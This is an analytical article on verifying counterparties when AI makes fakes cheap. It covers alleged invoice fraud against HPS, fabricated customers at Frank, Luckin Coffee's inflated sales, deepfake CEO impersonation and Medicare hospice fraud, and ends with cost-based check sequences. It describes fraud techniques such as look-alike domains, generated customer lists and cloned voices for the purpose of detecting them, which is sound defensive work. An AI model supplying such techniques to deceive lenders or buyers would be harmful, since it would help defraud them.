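The $26 million is only about 6% of the loans, but the lenders allege that "many, if not all" of the receivables were fictitious. Lawyers working for HPS found that every customer email used to verify the receivables over two years was fake, according to *The $430 Million Email* from the International Factoring Association, the invoice-finance industry's trade body. The lenders also allege that the companies used new loans to pay the interest on old ones. If so, the on-time interest payments that would normally reassure a lender came from the lenders' own money.

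When HPS raised its concerns, Brahmbhatt told it not to worry and then stopped answering the phone. The lenders say he and his companies sent their auditor more fabricated emails that July. An HPS official who went to his offices in Garden City, New York, found them locked and abandoned. He and his companies filed for bankruptcy in August. His lawyer denies the fraud allegations.

The bankruptcy filings list HPS as a creditor owed $552.7 million. By November 2025 it had written the loan down to zero, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Fraud Fears Loom After BlackRock's HPS Zeros Out Bad Loan* (2025). That month federal prosecutors in Brooklyn were looking into Brahmbhatt and at least two of his companies (Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Telecom Companies That Borrowed From BlackRock's HPS* (2025)).

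The latest court order, issued on September 25, 2026, gave the bankrupt companies until 2027 to propose a plan for repaying creditors. They had asked for more time because they were still trying to verify their own books independently. ElevenFlo's *Broadband Telecom Wins Third Plan Exclusivity Extension Into 2027* notes that the order doesn't determine what that investigation will show, so the fraud remains an allegation.

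If the lenders are right, the checkers chose the customers at random and got replies that didn't pass through the borrower's own address, but they didn't find the customers' addresses independently. The addresses apparently came from the borrower. A look-alike domain costs $20 a year, so domains for ten imaginary customers would cost $200 a year. If half the addresses were false, checking five at random against independently found websites would have exposed at least one 97% of the time.

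The lenders date the forged contracts back to at least 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, so the case shows how confirmation can fail without AI. AI could make the same trick easier to sustain, because an AI agent could run ten customers' mailboxes, answer lenders' follow-up questions and keep the customers' stories consistent.

### Counting rows at Frank

In 2021 JPMorgan Chase paid $175 million for Frank, a website that helped American students apply for financial aid. Its founder, Charlie Javice, claimed about 4.25 million customers when the real number was under 300,000. The bank had an outside company check the claim, but that company never contacted a customer.

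The bank asked for proof of Frank's customer numbers before buying the company. Javice objected that handing over customers' personal details would violate their privacy, so the two sides agreed that Acxiom, a data company, would examine the list instead. After Frank's head of engineering refused to invent the missing customers, Javice paid an outside data scientist $18,000 to generate them. Acxiom, whose job didn't include finding out whether the people existed, counted the records, checked which fields contained data and reported more than 4.25 million customers.

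Frank's managers also bought a list of real students from a marketing firm for about $105,000. This list and the invented one together cost roughly $123,000, or 0.07% of the price JPMorgan paid for Frank.

After the purchase, JPMorgan sent marketing emails to about 400,000 of the supposed customers. Only 28% arrived, compared with about 99% in a normal campaign. A test email to 500 of them before the purchase would have cost almost nothing. At the rate JPMorgan later found, about 360 of those emails would have bounced, compared with about 5 from a normal list. The bank could have met the privacy objection by having Acxiom send the emails and report only the totals.

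A jury convicted Javice of fraud in March 2025, and a judge sentenced her to about seven years in prison that September, according to the newsletter Frank on Fraud (no relation to the company). The data scientist made the list before chatbots existed. Anyone can now use a model to generate a similar list for very little money, so a check that only counts rows has lost most of its value.

### Counting customers at Luckin Coffee

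Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, reported rapidly growing sales in 2019. In January 2020 the investment firm Muddy Waters published an anonymous report about the company. The investigators had sent 1,510 people, most of them part-time, to watch and film the shops for whole trading days. They recorded 11,260 hours of video over 981 such days and collected more than 25,000 receipts from customers.

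Each shop sold an average of 263 items a day. Luckin had reported 444 for the third quarter of 2019, 69% more. Counting by the order numbers on receipts would have been much cheaper, but the investigators found that shops skipped numbers during the day.

Muddy Waters was betting that Luckin's shares would fall, which gave it a reason to exaggerate. Luckin denied the report, but in April 2020 it announced that its chief operating officer and other staff appeared to have fabricated about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million) in sales. It later agreed to pay the SEC a $180 million penalty.

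A smaller investigation would have found the gap. If daily sales vary between shops with a standard deviation of about 100 items, the average from 30 randomly chosen shop-days would have a standard error of about 18 items, and the gap was 181. At the investigators' rate of about 11.5 hours of video per shop-day, watching those 30 days would take about 345 hours and cost about $3,450 at $10 an hour. The other 951 shop-days made it much harder for Luckin to dismiss the result as bad luck in the choice of shops.

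To fool the people counting customers, someone would have had to send thousands of buyers into the right coffee shops, and AI can't generate those buyers. But counting works only where a business serves its customers in public. It wouldn't have helped HPS, because nobody can count wholesale phone traffic from the street.

### When the person who answers is an impostor

A phone call confirms a claim only if the right person is speaking. On November 5, 2026, U.S. prosecutors announced charges against three people over an alleged $129 million fraud (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's name for AI.) Police arrested the three in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and U.S. extradition requests are pending.

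According to an indictment described in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), a group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. An employee in the accounts department would get an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal. The group then called the employee by phone or video, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. The impostor sent the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major firm, another member of the group, who explained where to wire the money.

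Brinsa (2026) reports in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* that the lawyers' names belonged to real people, often at one of the world's 50 largest firms. An employee who looked up a name would have confirmed only that the lawyer existed. To learn whether that lawyer was on the phone, the employee would have had to hang up and call the firm's switchboard.

The callers had also planned for a careful employee. One of the accused kept a handwritten script for the lawyer's part, with lines saying that the company being bought was publicly listed and that nobody else at the employee's firm had signed the confidentiality agreement yet. The two people the employee heard from counted as one source because the first had supplied the second.

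At a New York investment bank, the group persuaded an employee to authorise a payment of about $2.85 million. The bank's back office stopped it, though the indictment doesn't explain why. A month later a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million in the same way. No court has tried the case. If the prosecutors are right, it is much better evidence about AI than the HPS loans, but it doesn't show how much of the $129 million depended on the cloned voices, since the script and the borrowed names needed no AI.

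Arranging a video call yourself isn't a complete answer either, because the other side may still control who joins. In another case from 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that staff at the American subsidiary of a telecommunications company hid an employee's departure. When human resources in Malaysia asked to see the employee on video, the staff allegedly had an impostor join the call, using an AI program to show the employee's face in place of his own.

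Contact details can be false even if they come from a convincing website. *United States of America v. Charles Cole* (2026), a grand jury indictment in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, accuses an investor of lying about his ability to pay for at least 239 million shares in the company now called Napster. He allegedly used fabricated bank records, sham correspondence and a fake website that mirrored a real organisation's. Anyone who followed a link in such correspondence to look up a phone number could have called the forger. A number that an AI assistant finds may also come from a planted page.

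So whoever calls back should:

- end the call and dial a number that the company already had on file, or one that two unconnected sources give
- ask the switchboard for the person, and not accept a mobile number from anyone on the first call
- confirm the receiving bank account separately, since the deal may be real and the account details false
- have a second employee, who wasn't on the call, release the payment.

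These rules don't protect against an accomplice who works for the bank or customer. Asking a second person in another department there makes the deception less likely to succeed, but requires another call.

### Other ways to check, and what they cost

A wholesaler that can't get an answer from anybody has other options. The costs here are rough guesses for the £30,000 camera order.

| Check | Cost to the wholesaler | What it reaches | How a sham can pass |
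|---|---|---|---|
| Bank data taken from the bank | A small fee, plus the supplier's consent | Balances, and who paid the supplier | Friendly accounts that pay each other |
| Call to a customer on the supplier's list | Under an hour | One past deal | An accomplice |
| References found independently | One to three hours | Customers the supplier didn't choose | Honest dealing until the big order |
| Test purchase | The price of the goods, less their resale value | Ability to deliver a small order | Buying the goods in a shop |
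| Site visit | About £400 and a day | Premises, stock and staff on that day | Borrowed stock in a rented unit |

**Bank data.** Lenders can often get a customer's transactions straight from the bank, with the customer's permission. *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny* (Martin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 two Australian firms that connect mortgage brokers with lenders urged brokers to verify this way. Blake Buchanan, who runs one of the firms, said that a payslip the client drops off will no longer protect a broker from "the allegation of being complicit".

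The warning followed a survey of 1,018 Australians in which 18% said they had used AI on home loan paperwork, and 10% said they had used it to create or alter bank statements. Both firms cautioned that this isn't a measure of fraud, since some of those people may only have tidied up a cover letter. Buchanan also described would-be fraudsters who subscribe to real payroll software and print "legitimate" payslips from it. Inspecting the payslip wouldn't reveal the deception, but comparing it with bank or tax records would.

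Bank data can still mislead. Christa Malkin of the other firm, AFG, gave the example of "salary staging", in which someone makes real payments that imitate a salary. She warned that the data confirms the numbers but doesn't fully explain them. A checker should therefore look at who sent the money. A telecoms company that really owed Brahmbhatt's firms money would have paid from an account in its own name. A lender can also require customers to pay into an account that the lender controls.

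The camera wholesaler is unlikely to see the supplier's transactions, but before a payment most British banks will check whether the name entered matches the name on the receiving account. The check is free and can reveal that a supplier's account belongs to somebody else, though it won't detect a sham supplier with an account in its own name.

**References found independently.** The wholesaler can look for customers that the supplier never mentioned, for example by asking camera shops near the warehouse or calling the trade association. It can also ask the retailer in Utrecht who else buys from the supplier. A real customer in a small trade usually knows a competitor who uses the same firm, whereas friends named by an accomplice will have little to say about deliveries. A former landlord or employee may know more than any customer, but could also have a grudge.

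**Test purchases.** A sham supplier can pass the £2,000 trial order suggested earlier by buying the cameras in shops for £2,200 and delivering them. It loses only about £200 and some time, which is little for a chance at £30,000. If the wholesaler doubles the order each time, from £2,000 to £4,000, £8,000 and £16,000, the sham loses about £3,000 before it is offered £32,000, and the process may take months. A supplier who insists on £30,000 this week makes this test impossible, which is itself worth noting.

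Paying after delivery protects the wholesaler better than any number of trial orders, but a small supplier may be unable to wait for its money. The two sides can instead use an escrow service, which holds the payment until the goods arrive, so long as the wholesaler chooses the service. Manhattan prosecutors have charged the chief executive of an escrow company, five other people and two companies over sham invoices that allegedly cost commercial lenders more than $76.4 million (Hoodline, 2026).

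A site visit can show things that documents don't, but only about what is on the premises. An inspector at Brahmbhatt's offices in 2023 might have met staff and learned nothing about whether T-Mobile owed him money. Visitors can also be misled about the stock they inspect. In the American salad oil scandal of 1963, inspectors measured tanks that a company had filled mostly with water under a layer of oil.

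The wholesaler should therefore give little notice of its visit, pick cartons from the back of the stack and open them. It should write down some serial numbers and ask the manufacturer, through its own contact, whether it sold those cameras to this supplier. It should also ask the building's owner who rents the unit and since when. If nobody can travel, an inspection firm near the warehouse can do the same, provided the wholesaler hires it.

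Whether the trip is worth £400 depends on the size of the order. If the odds are 9 to 1 that a supplier is genuine and the wholesaler has no other evidence, it loses an average of £300 on each £30,000 deal. Suppose it buys only when a visit satisfies it, which happens with about 90% of genuine suppliers and 5% of shams. For every thousand suppliers it visits, it makes £3,000 on each of 810 deals, loses £30,000 on each of 5 and spends £400,000 on travel, which leaves about £1,880 per supplier. On £3,000 orders with a £300 profit, the same visits would lose about £170 per supplier, and the wholesaler would do better to spend half an hour on the phone to Utrecht.

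## Which checks fail first and how to order them

A buyer can't run every check on every order, so it helps to know which ones AI has weakened most. The table ranks nine kinds of evidence by how much easier AI has made them to fake, starting with the most affected.

| | Evidence | Reason for its place | What the place rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polish and writing quality | A model supplies it directly for almost nothing | Measurements before and after ChatGPT |
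| 2 | Volume of reviews or coverage | The text is free, so a sham pays only for accounts and placement | Measured prices |
| 3 | Documents the counterparty supplies | A model can draft a whole consistent set, though facts outside the file can still contradict it | Practitioners' accounts and reasoning |
| 4 | Thin registers and template certificates | They were easy to obtain already, so AI had little left to damage | Cases that needed no AI |
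| 5 | Account histories | Agents can do the posting, but time has to pass, and reused accounts expose the dealer | Measurements, mostly from before AI |
| 6 | Dated records | Nobody can create a 2016 record now, though old companies and domains are for sale | Reasoning |
| 7 | Confirmation at source | A sham needs an accomplice, or a checker who uses the contact details it supplied | Cases, with no failure rate |
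| 8 | Physical presence | A sham has to rent, stock and staff a real place | Reasoning and a few cases |
| 9 | Money actually moved | A sham must have the money and risk losing it | Reasoning and a few cases |

This ranking orders checks by how much value they have lost because of AI, not by how strong they are now. An entry on a register that accepts whatever people file was weak evidence before AI and is about as weak now. Good writing used to be useful evidence but has lost nearly all of its value.

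Only the top ranking rests on proper before-and-after measurements. Galdin and Silbert found that tailored proposals practically stopped predicting good work, and Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and employers' replies fell by 52%. The Cambridge price index puts the price of an American phone-verified account at about 26 cents, which supports ranking the number of reviews second on sites that ask only for a phone number. The number of reviews belongs several places lower on Amazon, where a fake review still costs the seller about $26.

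Template certificates may belong higher than fourth, because a language model could reword each copy and hide the kind of repetition found in the Delve reports.

Dated records will move up the list after November 2027, when even a five-year-old domain may be younger than ChatGPT.

Where confirmation at source ranks depends on who supplied the contact details. The lenders in the HPS case allege that the "customers" who confirmed invoices wrote from the borrower's own look-alike domains. Such a confirmation is no better evidence than a document the borrower typed, so it ranks third.

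### Will AI tools restore the balance?

Checkers seem unlikely to catch up with fake text by using AI themselves. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors caught only 4% of one new model's rewrites, and detecting AI text wouldn't by itself show fraud, because honest firms also write with AI.

Software that looks for odd patterns in payments has a better record. In April 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, America's public health insurance for people on low incomes, set up a team to find doctors and laboratories whose Medicaid bills differ from their peers'. By late July it had flagged 50 of them without waiting for a complaint, according to Physicians Practice's *CMS fraud unit flags 50 Medicaid providers in first 88 days* (2026). One laboratory had collected $4.5 million in a year for repeating a once-in-a-lifetime genetic test on 520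 patients, and reviewers found that its paperwork was false. A language model could have written more convincing paperwork, but the repeat bills would still have been in the insurer's records.

CMS says it stopped more than $203 million in payments. That figure seems to include what Medicaid had already paid the flagged providers since January 2025, so it is a poor measure of the losses avoided. A similar team for Medicare, the programme mainly for older people, suspended $2.1 billion in payments to 453 providers in its first year, according to CMS. But a suspension shows only that CMS suspected a provider, not that the payments were improper. CMS's deputy administrator told Congress that the team also includes investigators, lawyers and police (Brandt, 2026). The total therefore doesn't show what the software contributed.

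British figures need the same care. Euronews (2025) reported that a "high-tech push" against public sector fraud had brought in about £110 million more than the year before, and that the government was launching an AI tool. According to the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment (FRA) Accelerator*, the tool reads the rules of a planned scheme and suggests how fraudsters might exploit them. It doesn't look for fraud cases, though readers could easily link it to the £110 million. The UK government credits data-matching, a much older technique, with stopping 37,000 false claims for a council tax discount, worth £36 million. In *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025), the National Audit Office expects quick returns from such technology "in theory", provided that public bodies have good linked data.

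AI agents can now do some of the investigating. *AMLBench* (2026) gives them real cases of cryptocurrency laundering. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked through the small Cashio case in 7 rounds and about 100,000 tokens, but needed 48 rounds and 7.1 million tokens for Bybit. These numbers measure effort, not accuracy. Tracing cryptocurrency also suits software unusually well, because a blockchain is a public ledger whose entries a launderer can't delete.

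It is less clear how such agents cope with people trying to fool them. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) looked at what developers had published. One system was tested on 500 credit card fraud investigations, mainly for whether it recovered the evidence and reasoned consistently. The tests did not cover deliberate deception or whether the system's confidence matched its accuracy. Another study had a model classify invented transaction networks and did not compare it with human analysts.

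So far the gains have gone mostly to governments, banks and platforms, which can compare thousands of firms' payments, the kind of evidence at the bottom of the table. A wholesaler with one supplier and six documents has no payment records to analyse.

### How frauds come to light

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), is the best-known survey of how frauds are discovered. It covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. Examining documents exposed 5%, and none of the remaining methods exposed more.

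Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers, suppliers, competitors and other outsiders supplied 34%. Tips exposed 43% of all the frauds, so outsiders' tips exposed about 15% (43% × 34%), as many as internal audit did.

Fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of these cases and false electronic ones in 28%, and only 11% of the cases involved no concealment. The typical fraud lasted a year. Employers had run background checks on 64% of the fraudsters before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing.

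The survey behind ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2026) has serious limits for due diligence. It covers only people who defrauded their own employer, according to its methodology page. Each examiner described the largest case they had recently completed, and only if they were reasonably sure who did it. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. The survey leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that a check prevented, such as when an employer rejected an applicant because of a forged diploma. The 5% for document examination and the 88% for clean background checks therefore understate what those checks achieve.

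The findings about tips probably carry over better, because people who deal with a dishonest firm every day notice things that are never recorded. Former employees, landlords and unpaid suppliers are the closest equivalent to these tipsters for someone checking a company from outside.

Unannounced checks also look useful. At organisations that ran surprise audits, the median fraud lasted 8 months and cost $74,000, compared with 16 months and $149,000 elsewhere. Organisations that run surprise audits are probably better managed in other ways too, so the audits may explain only part of the difference.

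### Will shams corrupt the sources instead?

If forged documents stop working, a sham company has more reason to bribe the bank clerk or customer the checker will contact, or to buy a genuine company. Either tactic would weaken the checks in the lower half of the table, which depend on people and records outside the sham's control.

Corruption appeared in 45% of the ACFE cases, and at least two people acted together in 49%. The median loss was $55,000 when a fraudster acted alone and $224,000 when there were accomplices. Corruption appeared in only 10% of cases in the 1996 survey, but that survey covered only the United States, so the increase may have little to do with fraudsters' choices.

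American hospices provide better evidence that shams change their approach when a check gets harder. Hospices care for dying patients, mostly at home, and Medicare pays them by the day. Sham hospices bill for patients who aren't dying or never agreed to enrol. California stopped licensing new hospices in January 2022. In Los Angeles County, the centre of the fraud, the number of new hospices joining Medicare fell from 447 that year to 100 the next, according to *Hospice and Home Health Program Integrity* (2026), a letter from the trade groups National Alliance for Care at Home and LeadingAge. Over the same period, the number of new home health agencies, which Medicare also pays, rose from 144 to 302. Some of these agencies were honest, but the groups see the surge as a sign of fraud.

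Fraudsters also buy companies that have already passed the checks. CMS's later nationwide moratorium on enrolling new hospices also covered certain changes of ownership. Its *Medicare Enrollment Moratoria Target Home Health, Hospice, and DMEPOS Suppliers* explains that fraudsters often use these changes to hide who is in control or to get back into Medicare.

Bribery is expensive, though, and cheaper computing doesn't change that. Under the forging inequality above, a bribe that raises a sham's chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points is worth up to £15,000 on a £30,000 camera order and $200,000 on a $400,000 order. A bribe also creates a witness, and employees' tips exposed about a quarter of the frauds in the survey. Corrupted sources are therefore mainly a problem for large deals, where asking a second person is worth the extra call.

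### When to stop checking

Suppose an importer is about to pay a supplier $400,000 in advance, and 4% of similar suppliers are shams that would keep the money. Without any checks, the importer's expected loss is 4% × $400,000 = $16,000. It can confirm a sale with one of the supplier's customers for $200, which catches 70% of shams, and then visit the supplier for $1,500, which catches 80% of those that remain.

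| Check | Expected loss beforehand | Loss avoided | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | $16,000 | $11,200 | $200 | $11,000 |
| Visit | $4,800 | $3,840 | $1,500 | $2,340 |
| Second visit | $960 | $768 | $1,500 | −$732 |

The importer should stop after one visit. Even the $768 is an overestimate, because a sham company that rented a convincing warehouse for the first visit will probably still have it for the second.

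The cheap check should come first because it reduces the loss that the expensive one can prevent. On a $100,000 prepayment, the expected loss is $4,000. If the importer visited first, the visit would avoid $3,200 of that loss and seem well worth its $1,500 cost. If the importer makes the phone call first, only $1,200 of expected loss remains, and the visit would avoid $960 of it, less than its cost. With these figures, a visit after a phone confirmation is worth its cost only for prepayments above about $156,000.

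Those sums ignore the genuine suppliers that a check turns away. Suppose the importer would earn $40,000 on the deal, the same tenth of the price as in the camera example, and can't find another supplier in time. If the confirmation wrongly rejects 5% of genuine suppliers, false alarms cost 5% × 96% × $40,000 = $1,920, and the net gain falls to about $9,100. If the visit then wrongly rejects 2% of the remaining genuine suppliers, that costs about $730, and its gain falls to about $1,600. (The visits cost slightly less than $1,500 on average, because the importer doesn't visit suppliers it has already rejected.)

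A good check can be worse than none if the rule for acting on its result is careless. In the earlier example, 30% of genuine suppliers got no confirmation when the wholesaler asked one customer. If the importer treats a missing confirmation as a failed check, turning away honest firms costs $11,520, more than the $11,000 the confirmation gains. Asking a second customer cuts the share without confirmation to 9% and the cost to about $3,500.

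Visits need a lower false-alarm rate to be worthwhile. This one is no longer worthwhile if it wrongly rejects more than about 6% of genuine suppliers, which could happen if the inspector assumes that an empty address means the supplier is fake. According to the letter from National Alliance for Care at Home and LeadingAge, Medicare's hospice visits led to 48 expulsions, 478 suspensions of billing rights and 318 address corrections, so in more than a third of these cases the hospice only had to update its address.

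The 4% share of shams matters as much as the other figures, and nobody knows it exactly. If the true share is 1%, the visit avoids a loss of only $960, and the importer should make the phone call but skip the visit.

### What honest newcomers pay

Honest new firms often lack the kinds of evidence that AI has damaged least, and buyers have little reason to judge them more leniently. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, workers' gains from the market fell by 4%, while employers' gains hardly changed.

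Medicare is the clearest recent example of a buyer shutting out newcomers. On May 13, 2026, it stopped enrolling new hospices and home health agencies nationwide for six months. In 2025, 688 had enrolled, and at that rate the freeze excluded about 340 firms, honest or not.

Existing firms can suffer as well. In April, 447 hospices learned that Medicare had suspended their payments because of the share of patients who had left their care alive (Home Health Line's *CMS contractor suspending hospice payments based on discharge rates*). A high share may mean that the patients were never dying, but doctors also get prognoses wrong, and the hospices weren't told what share would trigger a suspension. The task force behind the suspensions reportedly used AI to review billing data (Duane Morris' *US Government Puts Fraud and Abuse Focus on Hospice Care in California*). A suspension can last 18 months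 or longer (Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Payment Suspensions Emerge as a Key Tool in Federal Anti-Fraud Efforts*), and few small firms could go that long without their main source of income. A hospice can send a rebuttal but has no administrative appeal.

An investigator could also wrongly suspect a supplier because it shares an address or a former director with a failed company. Bloomberg Law's *Medicare Crackdown on Hospice Affiliations Threatening Providers* argues that CMS makes a similar mistake when it expels a hospice and then expels doctors and nursing homes that are linked to it but had no part in the misconduct.

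In several states, CMS also uses a gentler method than a freeze, admitting new hospices but reviewing their claims before paying. Through December 2025 it had reviewed 817 hospices this way and expelled 181 (22%), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Program Integrity in the Medicare Hospice Benefit* (2026). A freeze would also have shut out the other 636 hospices.

### Limiting the loss

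A private buyer can similarly change the terms of the deal so that a new supplier can start trading without a long record.

Staged payments are the simplest way to reduce the expected loss. Suppose the importer splits its $400,000 into four payments of $100,000 and makes each one only after the goods for the last have arrived. A sham supplier would do best to keep the first payment and disappear, because delivering real goods would cost about as much as the next payment brings in. The expected loss falls from $16,000 to $4,000, and the visit is no longer worth making. Equal stages are safer than trial orders that double in size, because the prospect of larger orders gives a sham supplier a reason to deliver the small ones. Payments on Freelancer.com are typically split into milestones in much the same way.

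The importer could also use escrow, which would cost $4,000 if the service charges 1% (an invented figure). The confirmation and the visit together cost about $5,300: $1,700 for the checks themselves, about $2,650 from turning away honest suppliers, and $960 in expected losses. Escrow is therefore slightly cheaper here, and it rejects no suppliers. The importer still has to inspect the goods before releasing the money, because a fraudulent supplier can ship worthless ones.

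A supplier can also put down a deposit that it loses if it doesn't deliver. At 8% interest, leaving $40,000 with an escrow company for three months costs an honest supplier $800. A sham supplier that disappears loses the whole $40,000, so the deposit is the kind of signal Spence had in mind. But some honest start-ups don't have $40,000 to deposit.

Small first orders suit suppliers that can't wait for payment. They work best if the buyer doesn't reveal how large the next order will be.

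These terms don't show who the supplier is, but they work when the buyer's main risk is losing the payment. A bank worried about money laundering, or a company giving a contractor access to its customers' data, can lose far more than it pays, so it still has to establish who it is dealing with. Until they finish the checks, the bank can set low transaction limits and the company can restrict the contractor to test data.

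### A sequence for an investigator

The camera wholesaler, or anyone else checking a firm from outside, could work in this order:

1. Work out the most it could lose, and try to reduce that with stages or escrow. The terms decide which checks are worth paying for.
2. Spend half an hour on free checks that could rule the supplier out, such as the company register, the website's history and the arithmetic in the papers. A clean result is only a reason to continue.
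3. Contact two customers through details it found itself, and check that the name on the bank account matches the supplier's.
4. Visit, or hire an inspector, if the expected loss that remains justifies the cost.
5. Ask the supplier about anything that doesn't fit before rejecting it.

The sequence leaves out the website's design and the number of reviews and articles. The wholesaler can check these for contradictions but should not count them in the supplier's favour.

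### A sequence for an auditor

An auditor can't change the terms of a client's deals or skip a required procedure because its expected value is low. It can choose where to spend extra hours, and the money is the best place to start:

1. View the bank balances on the bank's own system.
2. Pick customers from the complete sales ledger, find their contact details independently and ask what they owe. Then check whether they later paid, from accounts in their own names.
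3. Count stock without warning, and on the same day at different sites, so that nobody can move it from one to another.
4. Talk to staff outside the finance department, such as warehouse workers and drivers, and ask how people report concerns. ACFE's figures on tips make this a better use of an hour than studying the fonts on another invoice.
5. Compare the client's documents with all of this, and look for what doesn't match.

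### A sequence for a platform

Platforms have data that outsiders lack, and they can change the rules for everyone at once.

1. Make each identity cost something, for example by giving full weight only to reviews from accounts that bought the product.
2. Hold a new seller's takings until buyers have had time to complain, and shorten the delay as deliveries build up. This lets honest newcomers trade from the first day.
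3. Look for accounts that share devices, payment cards or reviewing patterns before examining what they wrote.
4. Use text detectors to decide what staff should look at, and never as the only reason to delete a review.
5. Tell a suspended seller what the problem is, and have a person hear the appeal.
6. Let a small random share of borderline sellers trade under tight limits instead of rejecting them all.

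The last step costs some money, because a few of those sellers will be shams, but it is one of the few ways a platform can learn how many honest firms it has been turning away.
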